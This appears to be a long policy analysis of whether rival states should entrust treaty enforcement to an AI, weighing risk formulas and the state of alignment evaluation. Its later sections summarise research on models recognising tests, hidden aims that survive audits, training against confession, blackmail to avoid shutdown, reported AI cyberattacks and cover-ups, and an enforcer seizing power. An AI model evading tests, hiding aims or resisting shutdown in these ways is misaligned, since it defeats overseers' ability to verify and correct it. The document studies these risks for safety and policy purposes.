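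A 20 per cent chance of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years gives a hazard rate of about 2.2 per cent a year, so the states should wait. If the same chance is spread over two years, the rate is 10.6 per cent a year, and they should install the enforcer now.

Waiting also becomes less worthwhile as the enforcer improves. If research kept halving p every year, a second year of waiting would be worthwhile only at a hazard rate below 2.6 per cent, and a third only below 1.3 per cent. At a hazard rate of 2.2 per cent, the states should wait two years and then install an enforcer with a 2.5 per cent chance of being misaligned.

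*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the general rule for when to deploy a superintelligent system that would protect humanity from other dangers. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a successful deployment grows by a larger percentage each year than the background hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of catastrophe from those other dangers. If the deployment risk falls by a tenth each year and the background rate is 0.1 per cent, waiting stops being worthwhile once the deployment risk is down to about 1 per cent. A government that put the yearly danger to itself at 1 per cent would deploy when the risk was still about 9 per cent. Binder points out that sharing a safety technique could therefore backfire by making the system just safe enough for a frightened government to deploy.

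#### Will the chance still be there?

The calculation about waiting assumes the states can still install the enforcer a year later. At a hazard rate of 2.2 per cent, they should not wait if there is more than about a one-in-three chance that the deal will collapse during that year and leave them with no enforcer.

The best way to wait would be under a pause, but a pause gets harder to sustain over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months. That leaves the leader less time to respond, and both countries have to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth maintaining after about 19 months.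 If both countries also commit to matching safety research, it lasts 25.5 months, just enough for the two-year wait above.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows why the hazard rate depends on how the states wait. Some of the danger comes from using a powerful AI system and builds up every month. The rest comes from building a stronger system and is absent during a pause. States that expect to pause should not use the hazard rate of a race, because they would overestimate the danger of waiting.

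The same paper stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In its scenario, a lab that put all its computing power into safety could halve the hazard in 2.9 months, but that figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments. If a year of research only cut p from 10 per cent to 9, waiting would be worthwhile only at a hazard rate below 1.1 per cent.

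### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) studies the same trade-off for superintelligence itself, considering only the interests of people already alive. He supposes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it went well and cured ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now raises their life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

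He then allows for delay. Safety work lowers the risk of launching, but people go on dying while they wait. In his basic model the best delay is

t* = (1/s) ln[x₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where x₀ is the risk today, s is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the formula gives a delay of about 1.6 years, when the risk is 3.4 per cent. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the risk soon becomes small, and very slow progress does so because waiting achieves little.

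These numbers don't apply to an enforcer. The 97 per cent figure depends on an enormous gain in lifespan and on counting human extinction as the loss of about 40 years for each person alive today. Enforcing a treaty would not bring that gain, so deaths from ageing should not count against delaying an enforcer, unless the delay also holds up medical progress.

A critic on the forum LessWrong granted that Bostrom's calculation was technically correct but complained that it assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one part of a more plausible moral view would imply, not endorsing that part as the whole truth. In a note introducing the paper online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

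His argument about when to pause is more useful here. He expects safety work to progress fastest in the first weeks or months after the real system exists, because researchers can then study it directly. This suggests that the states should do much of their waiting between building the enforcer and giving it any power. But a finished enforcer would be tempting to steal, or to switch on early in a crisis.

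Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is then to launch the system if it keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails, instead of fixing a date in advance. The states can use such tests to tell a terrible system from a passable one, but usually not to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one, which they need to do if the break-even point is 16 per cent.

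### How competition changes q

So far q has been a fixed number, but it depends on how rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus the team's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

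If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where μ is the highest possible capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent if there are five teams, and falls to zero if there are two teams with half the enmity.

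In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two bitter rivals know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind then knows that it has to cut corners to win. An AI verifier that told each state how advanced the other was would therefore increase the risk in this model.

However, the teams in that model cannot respond to each other's restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can. Each firm decides when to stop developing a dangerous technology, and Fudenberg and Koh say the model may also apply to states. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop gains little by stopping first. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring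 can do harm by giving each firm a reason to wait until the other has stopped.

A verifier that quickly reported a halt could therefore lower q without any power to punish. If it cut q from 20 per cent to 10, the break-even point for a full enforcer would fall from 16 per cent to 5.

#### Does a bigger danger restrain rivals?

The prospect of a worse catastrophe might frighten rivals into stopping. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low, either racing or restraint can last at intermediate levels, and racing is no longer stable when the danger is high enough. Hiding new capabilities makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

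*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for states. If a government thinks losing control of superintelligence would be bad enough, pausing is in its own interest.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues the opposite. If a catastrophe would ruin both rivals equally, it is as bad for the one that waits as for the one that moves first, so it cancels out when they compare the two choices, and they decide based on the fear of coming second. In Tan's model, a larger catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals launch despite a negative expected value, rather than slowing the race.

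The disagreement is over whether one state can make itself safer by stopping. In Roussel and colleagues' model it can, because a state that pauses takes maximum precautions. Tan assumes that the race has already begun and that a rival will continue regardless, so stopping does not protect the state that stops. Better evidence of danger would then not lower q much, and the states would need something that restrains them both. If Roussel and colleagues are right, the same evidence could persuade governments to stop on their own, making an enforcer less necessary.

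*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a shared limit on research could reduce the risk of catastrophe from a race between AI companies. In its model, three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the limit, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If human inspectors could uphold such a limit between states, q would already be lower than the 5 per cent assumed here for an aligned enforcer. But the 75 per cent is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, so the model estimates only how much a limit might help if a race is that dangerous.

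### Disputed and self-serving inputs

In several of these models, the most important number is somebody's judgment. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. They cite surveys in which the typical researcher put the risk of extinction at around 5 per cent, and an older one in which respondents put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. Fifteen per cent lies between these figures but doesn't follow from them.

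Estimates can also mislead if they cover different periods. A hazard rate that gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years gives 67 per cent over fifty. If a forecaster counts everything a misaligned enforcer might ever do but only ten years of racing, the enforcer will look worse than it should.

Some parties also have reasons to exaggerate q. With kc at 1, adding 10 points to q raises p* by about 10.5 points, so a company that hoped to build the enforcer could make a doubtful machine look acceptable by exaggerating q, without saying anything false about the machine. A government that liked the proposed terms would have the same motive. A state that expected to win the race might understate q instead. A misaligned AI might create the danger, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's story.

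An early estimate of q would also help, and the same forecasters should estimate r for the same period. Someone who thinks rival states are bound to blunder into war should explain why an aligned enforcer would stop them.

### Permanent losses

The hardest input to estimate may be k, because people might recover from a war caused by a race, while a hostile enforcer might rule forever. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction or worse. If rule by a hostile enforcer were 100 times as bad as the war and c were 0.5, p* would be 0.3 per cent.

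Permanent tyranny could also arise without a machine in charge. On the website Econlib (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Any such risk belongs in q if it comes from competition between states, and in r if an aligned enforcer would make it more likely.

States that are unsure about k should average the losses across the possibilities before working out p*, because they have to decide before they know which kind of enforcer they would get. Suppose they think a misaligned enforcer is equally likely to be a mild nuisance, with kc at 0.3, or a permanent disaster, with kc at 10. The average kc is 5.15, so p* is about 3 per cent. Averaging the two break-even points, 60 per cent and 1.5 per cent, would wrongly give about 31 per cent. The worst outcomes therefore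 have the most influence on the decision, even if they are no more likely than the mild ones.

### Aversion to risk

Most people would refuse a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them at once. Bostrom accounts for this by valuing each extra year less the longer a life already is. When he assumes a level of caution typical of health economics, the best delay before launching superintelligence gets somewhat longer, but his overall conclusions hardly change.

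A cautious government need not reject an enforcer, because going without one also risks catastrophe. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, even a very cautious government should choose whichever option makes catastrophe less likely, and p* stays the same. Caution changes p* when one catastrophe is worse. Suppose a misaligned enforcer would certainly cause a disaster twice as bad as the one the states already risk, and a cautious government treats it as four times as bad. Caution then lowers p* from about 8 per cent to 4. If the race could end in the worse catastrophe, the same caution would favour the enforcer.

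## How well can an enforcer's alignment be checked today?

To use the break-even formula, governments would need an evidence-based estimate of p, the chance that the enforcer is misaligned. AI developers can supply plenty of test results, but most of these measure something other than p.

An enforcer can make mistakes, such as misreading a satellite image or taking a hospital's data centre for a forbidden training run. Testers can measure how often this happens. An enforcer can also have an aim that its makers don't know about, and it might then make no mistakes at all for years. Testers can't measure a rate for hidden aims, because the finished system either has one or doesn't, and p describes how unsure the states are about which is true. A test report showing 99.99 per cent accuracy may therefore barely change p, though a minister could easily take it to mean a 1-in-10,000 chance of betrayal.

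### Measuring the error rate

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three for tests that turn up no failures. If a system fails each trial with probability f, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of f at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials, and a single failure raises the total to roughly 47,000.

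Software can run that many trials quickly because many copies can work at once. Preparing the cases would take the most work, since experts from both sides would have to agree in advance on what the treaty requires in each one. They would also need separate sets of cases for missed breaches and for false accusations, because an enforcer that never accused anybody would get a perfect score on 30,000 innocent data centres. Even with an error rate of 1 in 10,000, an enforcer making 1,000 decisions a day would get one wrong about every ten days.

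The trials also have to be independent, and it is easy to count ones that aren't. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and turned them into 9,514 prompts by swapping countries and adding sentences. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight AI models, which produced about 47,600 answers per model. Their questions have no correct answers, but if a model got everything right on a similar test that did, counting every answer as a trial would put its error rate below 1 in 15,000. Answers to variants of one scenario tend to be right or wrong together, however, so the scenario is a better unit, and it is the one Jensen and colleagues use. With 151 trials, the bound is 2 per cent, about 300 times weaker.

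### When the test is unlike the job

The rule of three bounds the error rate under conditions like those of the test. If the enforcer can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each, 30,000 clean tests bound only its error rate in tests.

Current models can often tell whether they are being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts of AI sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random test as more test-like than a random real session, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google outscored that company's older ones, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

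A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Li and colleagues asked the models outright, so their scores show what a model can do when prompted, not whether it thinks about tests unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' mentions of being in a test have little effect on their behaviour. That is reassuring about the models they studied. However, *A Calibrated Instrument* also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. If that happened with an enforcer, states would have no test result to negotiate over.

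Access to a model's internal workings could help inspectors check its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined represent tests and real use differently internally, which gives inspectors a signal to look for. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity during a test, and it behaved as it did with real users. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) draws on related work at Anthropic in which simple adjustments of this kind beat more complex methods. States that built an enforcer together would have the access to try this, but they would be less sure of the result than Hua and colleagues, who had trained the behaviour into the model themselves and knew what it did outside the test.

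Testing is even harder when the decisive situation comes up only once. An enforcer might turn on the states as soon as it controlled most of the world's chips, and at no other time. Both it and a loyal enforcer would rule correctly on 30,000 test cases, so the results could not help the states tell which one they had. The states also could not estimate how often it fails in that situation, because they would get only one trial.

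Long testing works against a misaligned system that occasionally misbehaves in tests. Suppose the states initially put p, the probability that the enforcer is misaligned, at 20 per cent, and a misaligned system would misbehave in one test in 1,000. Then 5,000 clean tests bring p down to about 0.2 per cent. But some misaligned systems might never misbehave in a test. If half of them never would, p cannot fall below about 11 per cent, however many tests the states run. Nobody knows the true share, and more clean tests won't reveal it.

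### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditors can also search for a hidden aim instead of waiting for it to show. Researchers test how well this works by training a model to have a secret, then asking people who don't know the secret to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test with a model trained to exploit flaws in how its developers scored its answers. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is a good result, but it comes from only four teams and one model.

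Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. Some of the behaviours are silly, such as becoming drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Another, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, is just what a treaty partner would fear. The auditor was an AI, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

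With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second AI to write varied openings for the model to continue, raised that to 58 per cent. Success depended even more on how the model had been trained. The best tool succeeded 87 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour by reading documents about it and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across all the tools was 22 per cent, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points.

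Tools that examine a model's internals helped the auditor surprisingly little. They raised the average success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on the easiest models and lowered it slightly on those trained more strongly against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools could distract the auditor. Some made a model admit to faults it didn't have, which the auditor then investigated. The auditor also sometimes failed to use good evidence. In one case a tool picked out features connected with programming tests, where the hidden behaviour lay, but the auditor still asked only general questions about coding.

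States would gain far more from adding a second audit method than from repeating a weak one, because runs of the same audit tend to miss the same things. Using conversation alone, the auditor spotted a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it recognised opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. With a different tool, it found that same opposition in 15 of 16. States therefore can't count on ten runs of an audit with a 22 per cent success rate to find the secret more than nine times in ten, as they could if the runs were independent.

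These rates could understate how well a real audit of an enforcer would do, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the states would use the best auditors they had. They could also overstate it, because researchers planted each secret with a short burst of narrow training, which tends to leave traces. An aim that developed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more thinly through the system. All 56 models had something to find, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a model that had no secret. False accusations matter a lot because a state that disliked the treaty could use one as an excuse to leave.

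### Does good training carry over?

States would depend less on audits if they knew that a certain kind of training reliably produced the right aims. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which training carries over to new situations. They tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could do something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, because both had finished their initial training before these dilemmas became public.

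Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of the tests. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but this cut the rate only to 15 per cent. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and more examples brought it to about 1 per cent.

In the most efficient training data, which was quite unlike the tests, a person faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice. This data achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave and why, also helped when combined with stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one experiment, the combination cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate experiment,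 the benefits of the documents lasted through later rounds of training.

So alignment training can carry over, at least between some situations. But Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the ones in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In unfamiliar situations, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This training had made the tests much less useful as evidence while doing little about the underlying problem. States building an enforcer should therefore keep some of their tests away from the engineers who train it.

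They also found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, apparently because it then drew less on the character that Anthropic had trained into it. An enforcer would have an unfamiliar name and a job that no AI has done before, so there is a small reason to worry that it might do the same. Even for Claude, Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

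Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was gloomier. Lindsey, who belongs to the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because Kutasov and colleagues showed that some methods carry over much better than others in particular experiments, while Lindsey was describing how training often turns out in practice. For a state deciding whether to have an enforcer, Lindsey's description is probably the better guide, because the enforcer would face situations that nobody had picked for an experiment.

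Lindsey also reports incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These incidents don't prove that any of the systems had a lasting hidden aim, but they make it hard to argue that p is low because nothing has gone wrong so far.

One of the easiest checks to run is also getting weaker. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An enforcer would have to be about as capable as the systems it policed, so its reasoning would probably be hard to monitor too.

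### Judgement in a crisis

Even an enforcer with no hidden aim might make a terrible decision under pressure. Two studies of AI models in nuclear crises suggest that routine tests may not measure this kind of error.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then privately chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and Claude in 86 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. In 329 turns, no model picked one of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing.

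GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Testing either model only in calm conditions would have produced a long and accurate record that was a poor guide to how it acted under pressure.

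Payne's games were very different from treaty enforcement, because the models led states that could win or lose, whereas an enforcer should have no side. There were only twenty-one games, and the ones with deadlines also had different stories, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Newer models may also behave differently. But an enforcer would face deadlines too, for example if a state were a week away from finishing a forbidden system.

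Jensen and colleagues tested consistency on a larger scale. On prompts about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that leaves some randomness in the answers. Developers could turn that down, which would make an enforcer more predictable but would not improve its judgment. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons also varied by model, from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, so a single average would describe it badly.

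Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues note that it may be reasonable to advise different countries differently. An enforcer, however, is supposed to treat the same breach the same way whoever commits it. States could check this by swapping the country names in thousands of otherwise identical cases. Favouritism is one of the few loyalty concerns that ordinary testing can detect well, unless the enforcer shows it only in a real crisis.

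### What has improved, and what rivals could add

There is a reasonable case for optimism. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Developers have also learned to fix particular faults faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI systems to work on ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The AI systems' best methods reduced all ten, and also worked on tests the systems had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers, each given up to eight hours for the same job, produced less effective methods.

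If AI can do this kind of work, a year of preparation might achieve much more than it did in the past, which strengthens the case for waiting. But each of the ten problems already had a public test that gave an automated researcher a score to improve, and nobody has a reliable score for hidden aims.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is working on something closer to what the states need. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of calculating the chance of a catastrophic failure from the model's structure, without having seen such a failure. Such a method would not depend on the enforcer behaving naturally in tests, and it could cover a situation that happens only once. It is still a research plan with several missing parts.

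Rival states could also check an enforcer in ways that a single company can't. Nobody has tried joint training and inspection of this kind, so the argument for it rests on reasoning about incentives. A company that audits its own model would like it to pass, whereas a state that suspects its rival of inserting a secret loyalty has a strong motive to find it and can assign an intelligence service to the search. Each side could write tests that the other never sees, which would avoid the problem that Kutasov and colleagues found. Shared access to the system's data and internals would matter too, since Sheshadri and colleagues report an earlier exercise in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were underperforming on purpose.

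The states' most useful step might be to test the auditors. Each state would plant secret loyalties in some copies of the enforcer, leave other copies unchanged, and give them all to the other side to audit. If the auditors found 45 of 50 planted loyalties and wrongly flagged 2 of 50 clean copies, the states would have error rates measured on this system instead of rates borrowed from other systems. The detection rate would apply only to planted loyalties, though, and an aim that arose by accident might be harder to find.

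Rivalry protects better against sabotage than against accidents. Each state would mostly search for sabotage by its rival, and if both relied on similar training methods and similar AI auditors, they could both miss the same accidental flaw. A state that discovered a weakness would have to decide whether to report it or keep it secret to exploit later. An enforcer that one government secretly knows how to manipulate is misaligned in practice, even if it passed every inspection. The states could offer a large reward for reporting flaws, but it would have to be worth more to the state that found the flaw than control of the enforcer.

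### What value of p could the states defend?

How much an audit changes p depends on how often it would catch a misaligned system. The table uses three success rates from the AuditBench experiments: 22 per cent for the hardest models, 58 per cent for the best tool overall, and 87 per cent for the best tool on the easiest models. It shows what p would be after the enforcer passed, starting from invented values. It makes the generous assumption that the audit never flags an aligned system as misaligned.

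| p before the audit | Audit catches 22% | Audit catches 58% | Audit catches 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 44% | 30% | 12% |

The results run from below 1 per cent to 44 per cent. Much of that spread comes from the starting value, which nobody has measured. Someone who thinks current training mostly works might start at 5 per cent, citing Hubinger's judgement and the progress that Kutasov and colleagues made. Someone who gives more weight to Lindsey's incidents, and to how new the job would be, might start at 50 per cent, and neither could refute the other with present evidence.

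No single value of p is defensible today. A range from about 1 per cent to about 45 per cent is easier to defend, though even that relies on success rates from audits of fairly small models in which researchers had planted secrets. A claim that p is well below 1 per cent would have to rest almost entirely on the claimant's starting assumption, because no published audit is good enough to support it. Even if the states started from an estimate of 5 per cent, to bound p at 1 in 10,000 they would need an audit that missed only about one misaligned system in 500. To show that an audit was that good, they would have to run it on about 1,500 realistic misaligned systems without missing one.

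This range makes the decision difficult. In the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and two equally bad disasters, the break-even probability was about 16 per cent. Two governments could accept every figure in the same audit, yet one could put the probability above 16 per cent and the other below it.

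## How much residual uncertainty is tolerable, and does it depend on the enforcer's powers?

Governments could agree on the chance that an enforcer is misaligned and still disagree about whether that chance is low enough. One might require only that the states be safer with the enforcer than without it. Another might refuse any enforcer whose risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, as regulators do with aircraft. A very cautious government might want to rule out the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is.

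### Three standards, one machine

Suppose again that the states face a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe without an enforcer and a 5 per cent chance with an aligned one. The candidate enforcer has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, in which case it would certainly cause an equally bad catastrophe. The total risk with the enforcer is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or just under 10 per cent.

| Standard | Comparison | Verdict |
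|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | 10% risk with the enforcer, 20% without | Install |
| Ceiling of 1% on the chance that the enforcer causes a catastrophe | 5% against 1% | Reject |
| Avoid the worst possible outcome | Both choices could end equally badly | No verdict |

Comparing the machine with the baseline requires an estimate of how dangerous the race is, and anyone who wants the machine installed can exaggerate that estimate. States that instead fixed a ceiling years in advance, without relying on such an estimate and before anybody had a machine to promote, would find it harder to talk themselves into accepting a bad machine. But the ceiling seems perverse here, since it rejects a machine that would halve the danger, and states would be stuck with it if the race turned out to be far more dangerous than they had thought.

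The rule of avoiding the worst outcome does not settle the choice in the table, because the race could end as badly as the enforcer. But if the race could at worst lead to a war that most people would survive, while the enforcer might kill everyone, we would have to reject the enforcer under this rule even if the chance of misalignment were one in a billion. That is hard to defend when the race carries a 20 per cent chance of war.

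A milder version suits a government that has only a range for the chance of misalignment, such as the 1 to 45 per cent that today's audits can support. The government compares how much it could regret each choice. If it installs the enforcer and the true figure is 45 per cent, the total risk is about 48 per cent, which is 28 points higher than with no enforcer. If it refuses and the true figure is 1 per cent, the risk is 20 per cent, which is 14 points higher than with the enforcer. On these numbers it should refuse. But if the race carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, the enforcer would be slightly safer even at 45 per cent, so uncertainty within that range would no longer affect the decision.

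### What arms control accepted

American negotiators could never be certain that the Soviet Union was keeping its promises. According to a Congressional Research Service paper (1982), experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a capability that nobody could attain. Instead, they discussed how adequate verification was and graded their confidence in five steps from very low to high.

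In the 1970s, officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Reagan's officials thought this standard was too lax because they believed the Soviet Union would also break minor provisions, and that letting it do so would hurt the United States politically. They asked for "effective" verification, which would also catch violations with no military importance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the two standards were quite similar in practice.

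The arms negotiator Paul Nitze gave senators the best-known test of adequate verification during hearings on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, Nitze said the United States should be able to detect a significant violation early enough to "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". Secretary of State James Baker repeated this test in 1992 and added that verification should also reveal patterns of small violations that posed no immediate risk.

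That missile treaty shows how much error a good agreement can survive. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under it. But in 1990, East Germany announced that it was eliminating some SS-23s, a banned type of missile. Washington then learned that the Soviet Union had passed 72 SS-23s to three allies. The United States had not asked about such transfers during the negotiations, partly because it didn't want to discuss missiles it controlled jointly with West Germany. Washington concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty, but that the treaty had still made the West safer on balance.

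Verifiers have made false accusations too. In 1987, Reagan accused the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation of a limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. American agencies had split three to three over the evidence, which depended on how strongly the rock at the Soviet test site carried shock waves. Hafemeister, who worked on the question at the State Department, writes that their correction for the rock was much too low. The United States dropped the charge in 1990 after measuring a test at the site. The false accusation did little harm because people had three years to find the mistake. An AI enforcer with orders to punish "likely" violations at once might have started a war because of it.

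Harack and co-authors point out in their report for an Oxford research programme that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. They treat the necessary level of certainty as a political choice and distinguish it from coverage. Inspectors might know everything about 80 per cent of a rival's computing hardware and nothing about the rest. That could be enough if a forbidden project needed most of a country's chips, but a fifth of a superpower's chips might be enough for a dangerous project. States can raise their certainty by adding inspections and sensors, but this takes money and time and requires giving up some secrecy.

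Governments have often strengthened verification after it failed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, each of which had grown out of a weaker one. The early inspection system for countries without nuclear weapons repeatedly missed secret sites, and governments made inspections much stricter after Iraq nearly built a bomb. They could learn this way because a failed inspection left them free to try again.

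#### Nitze's test applied to the enforcer

States could ask Nitze's question about the enforcer itself: if it began to pursue its own aims, would they find out in time, and could they deny it the benefit? An AI verifier that falsified its reports might pass this test, because each state would still have satellites and spies and could stop relying on the AI. An enforcer stronger than all the states combined would fail even if they detected the problem immediately, because they could do nothing about it. By this standard, how much doubt states can tolerate depends heavily on how much power the AI has.

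Part of the test applies poorly to an AI enforcer. In *SALT II*, a paper for a mock Senate hearing, Milburn and Watman (1979) allowed at least ten years for a major weapons programme to get from research to deployment. A cheat would leave traces throughout that time. A misaligned enforcer might obey the treaty perfectly until it seized power, so there might be no small violation to detect beforehand.

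In arms control, detecting violations was also easier than responding to them. According to an article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a treaty is effectively verifiable only if states have remedies that can reverse the damage from a violation in time. A working paper from the Deep Cuts arms-control project calls responding to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes. An AI enforcer would strengthen the response to a state that cheated, but could leave people with no way to respond if the enforcer itself misbehaved.

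### What reactors and aircraft have to achieve

Industrial regulators set numerical standards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants a nuclear plant's accidents to add little to its neighbours' risk of dying in other accidents, and the plant's operation to add little to the local risk of dying of cancer, with each increase limited to 0.1 per cent of the existing risk. Lecture notes by Kadak (2008) put the annual risk of dying of cancer at about 2 in 1,000, so a plant may add about 2 in a million a year.

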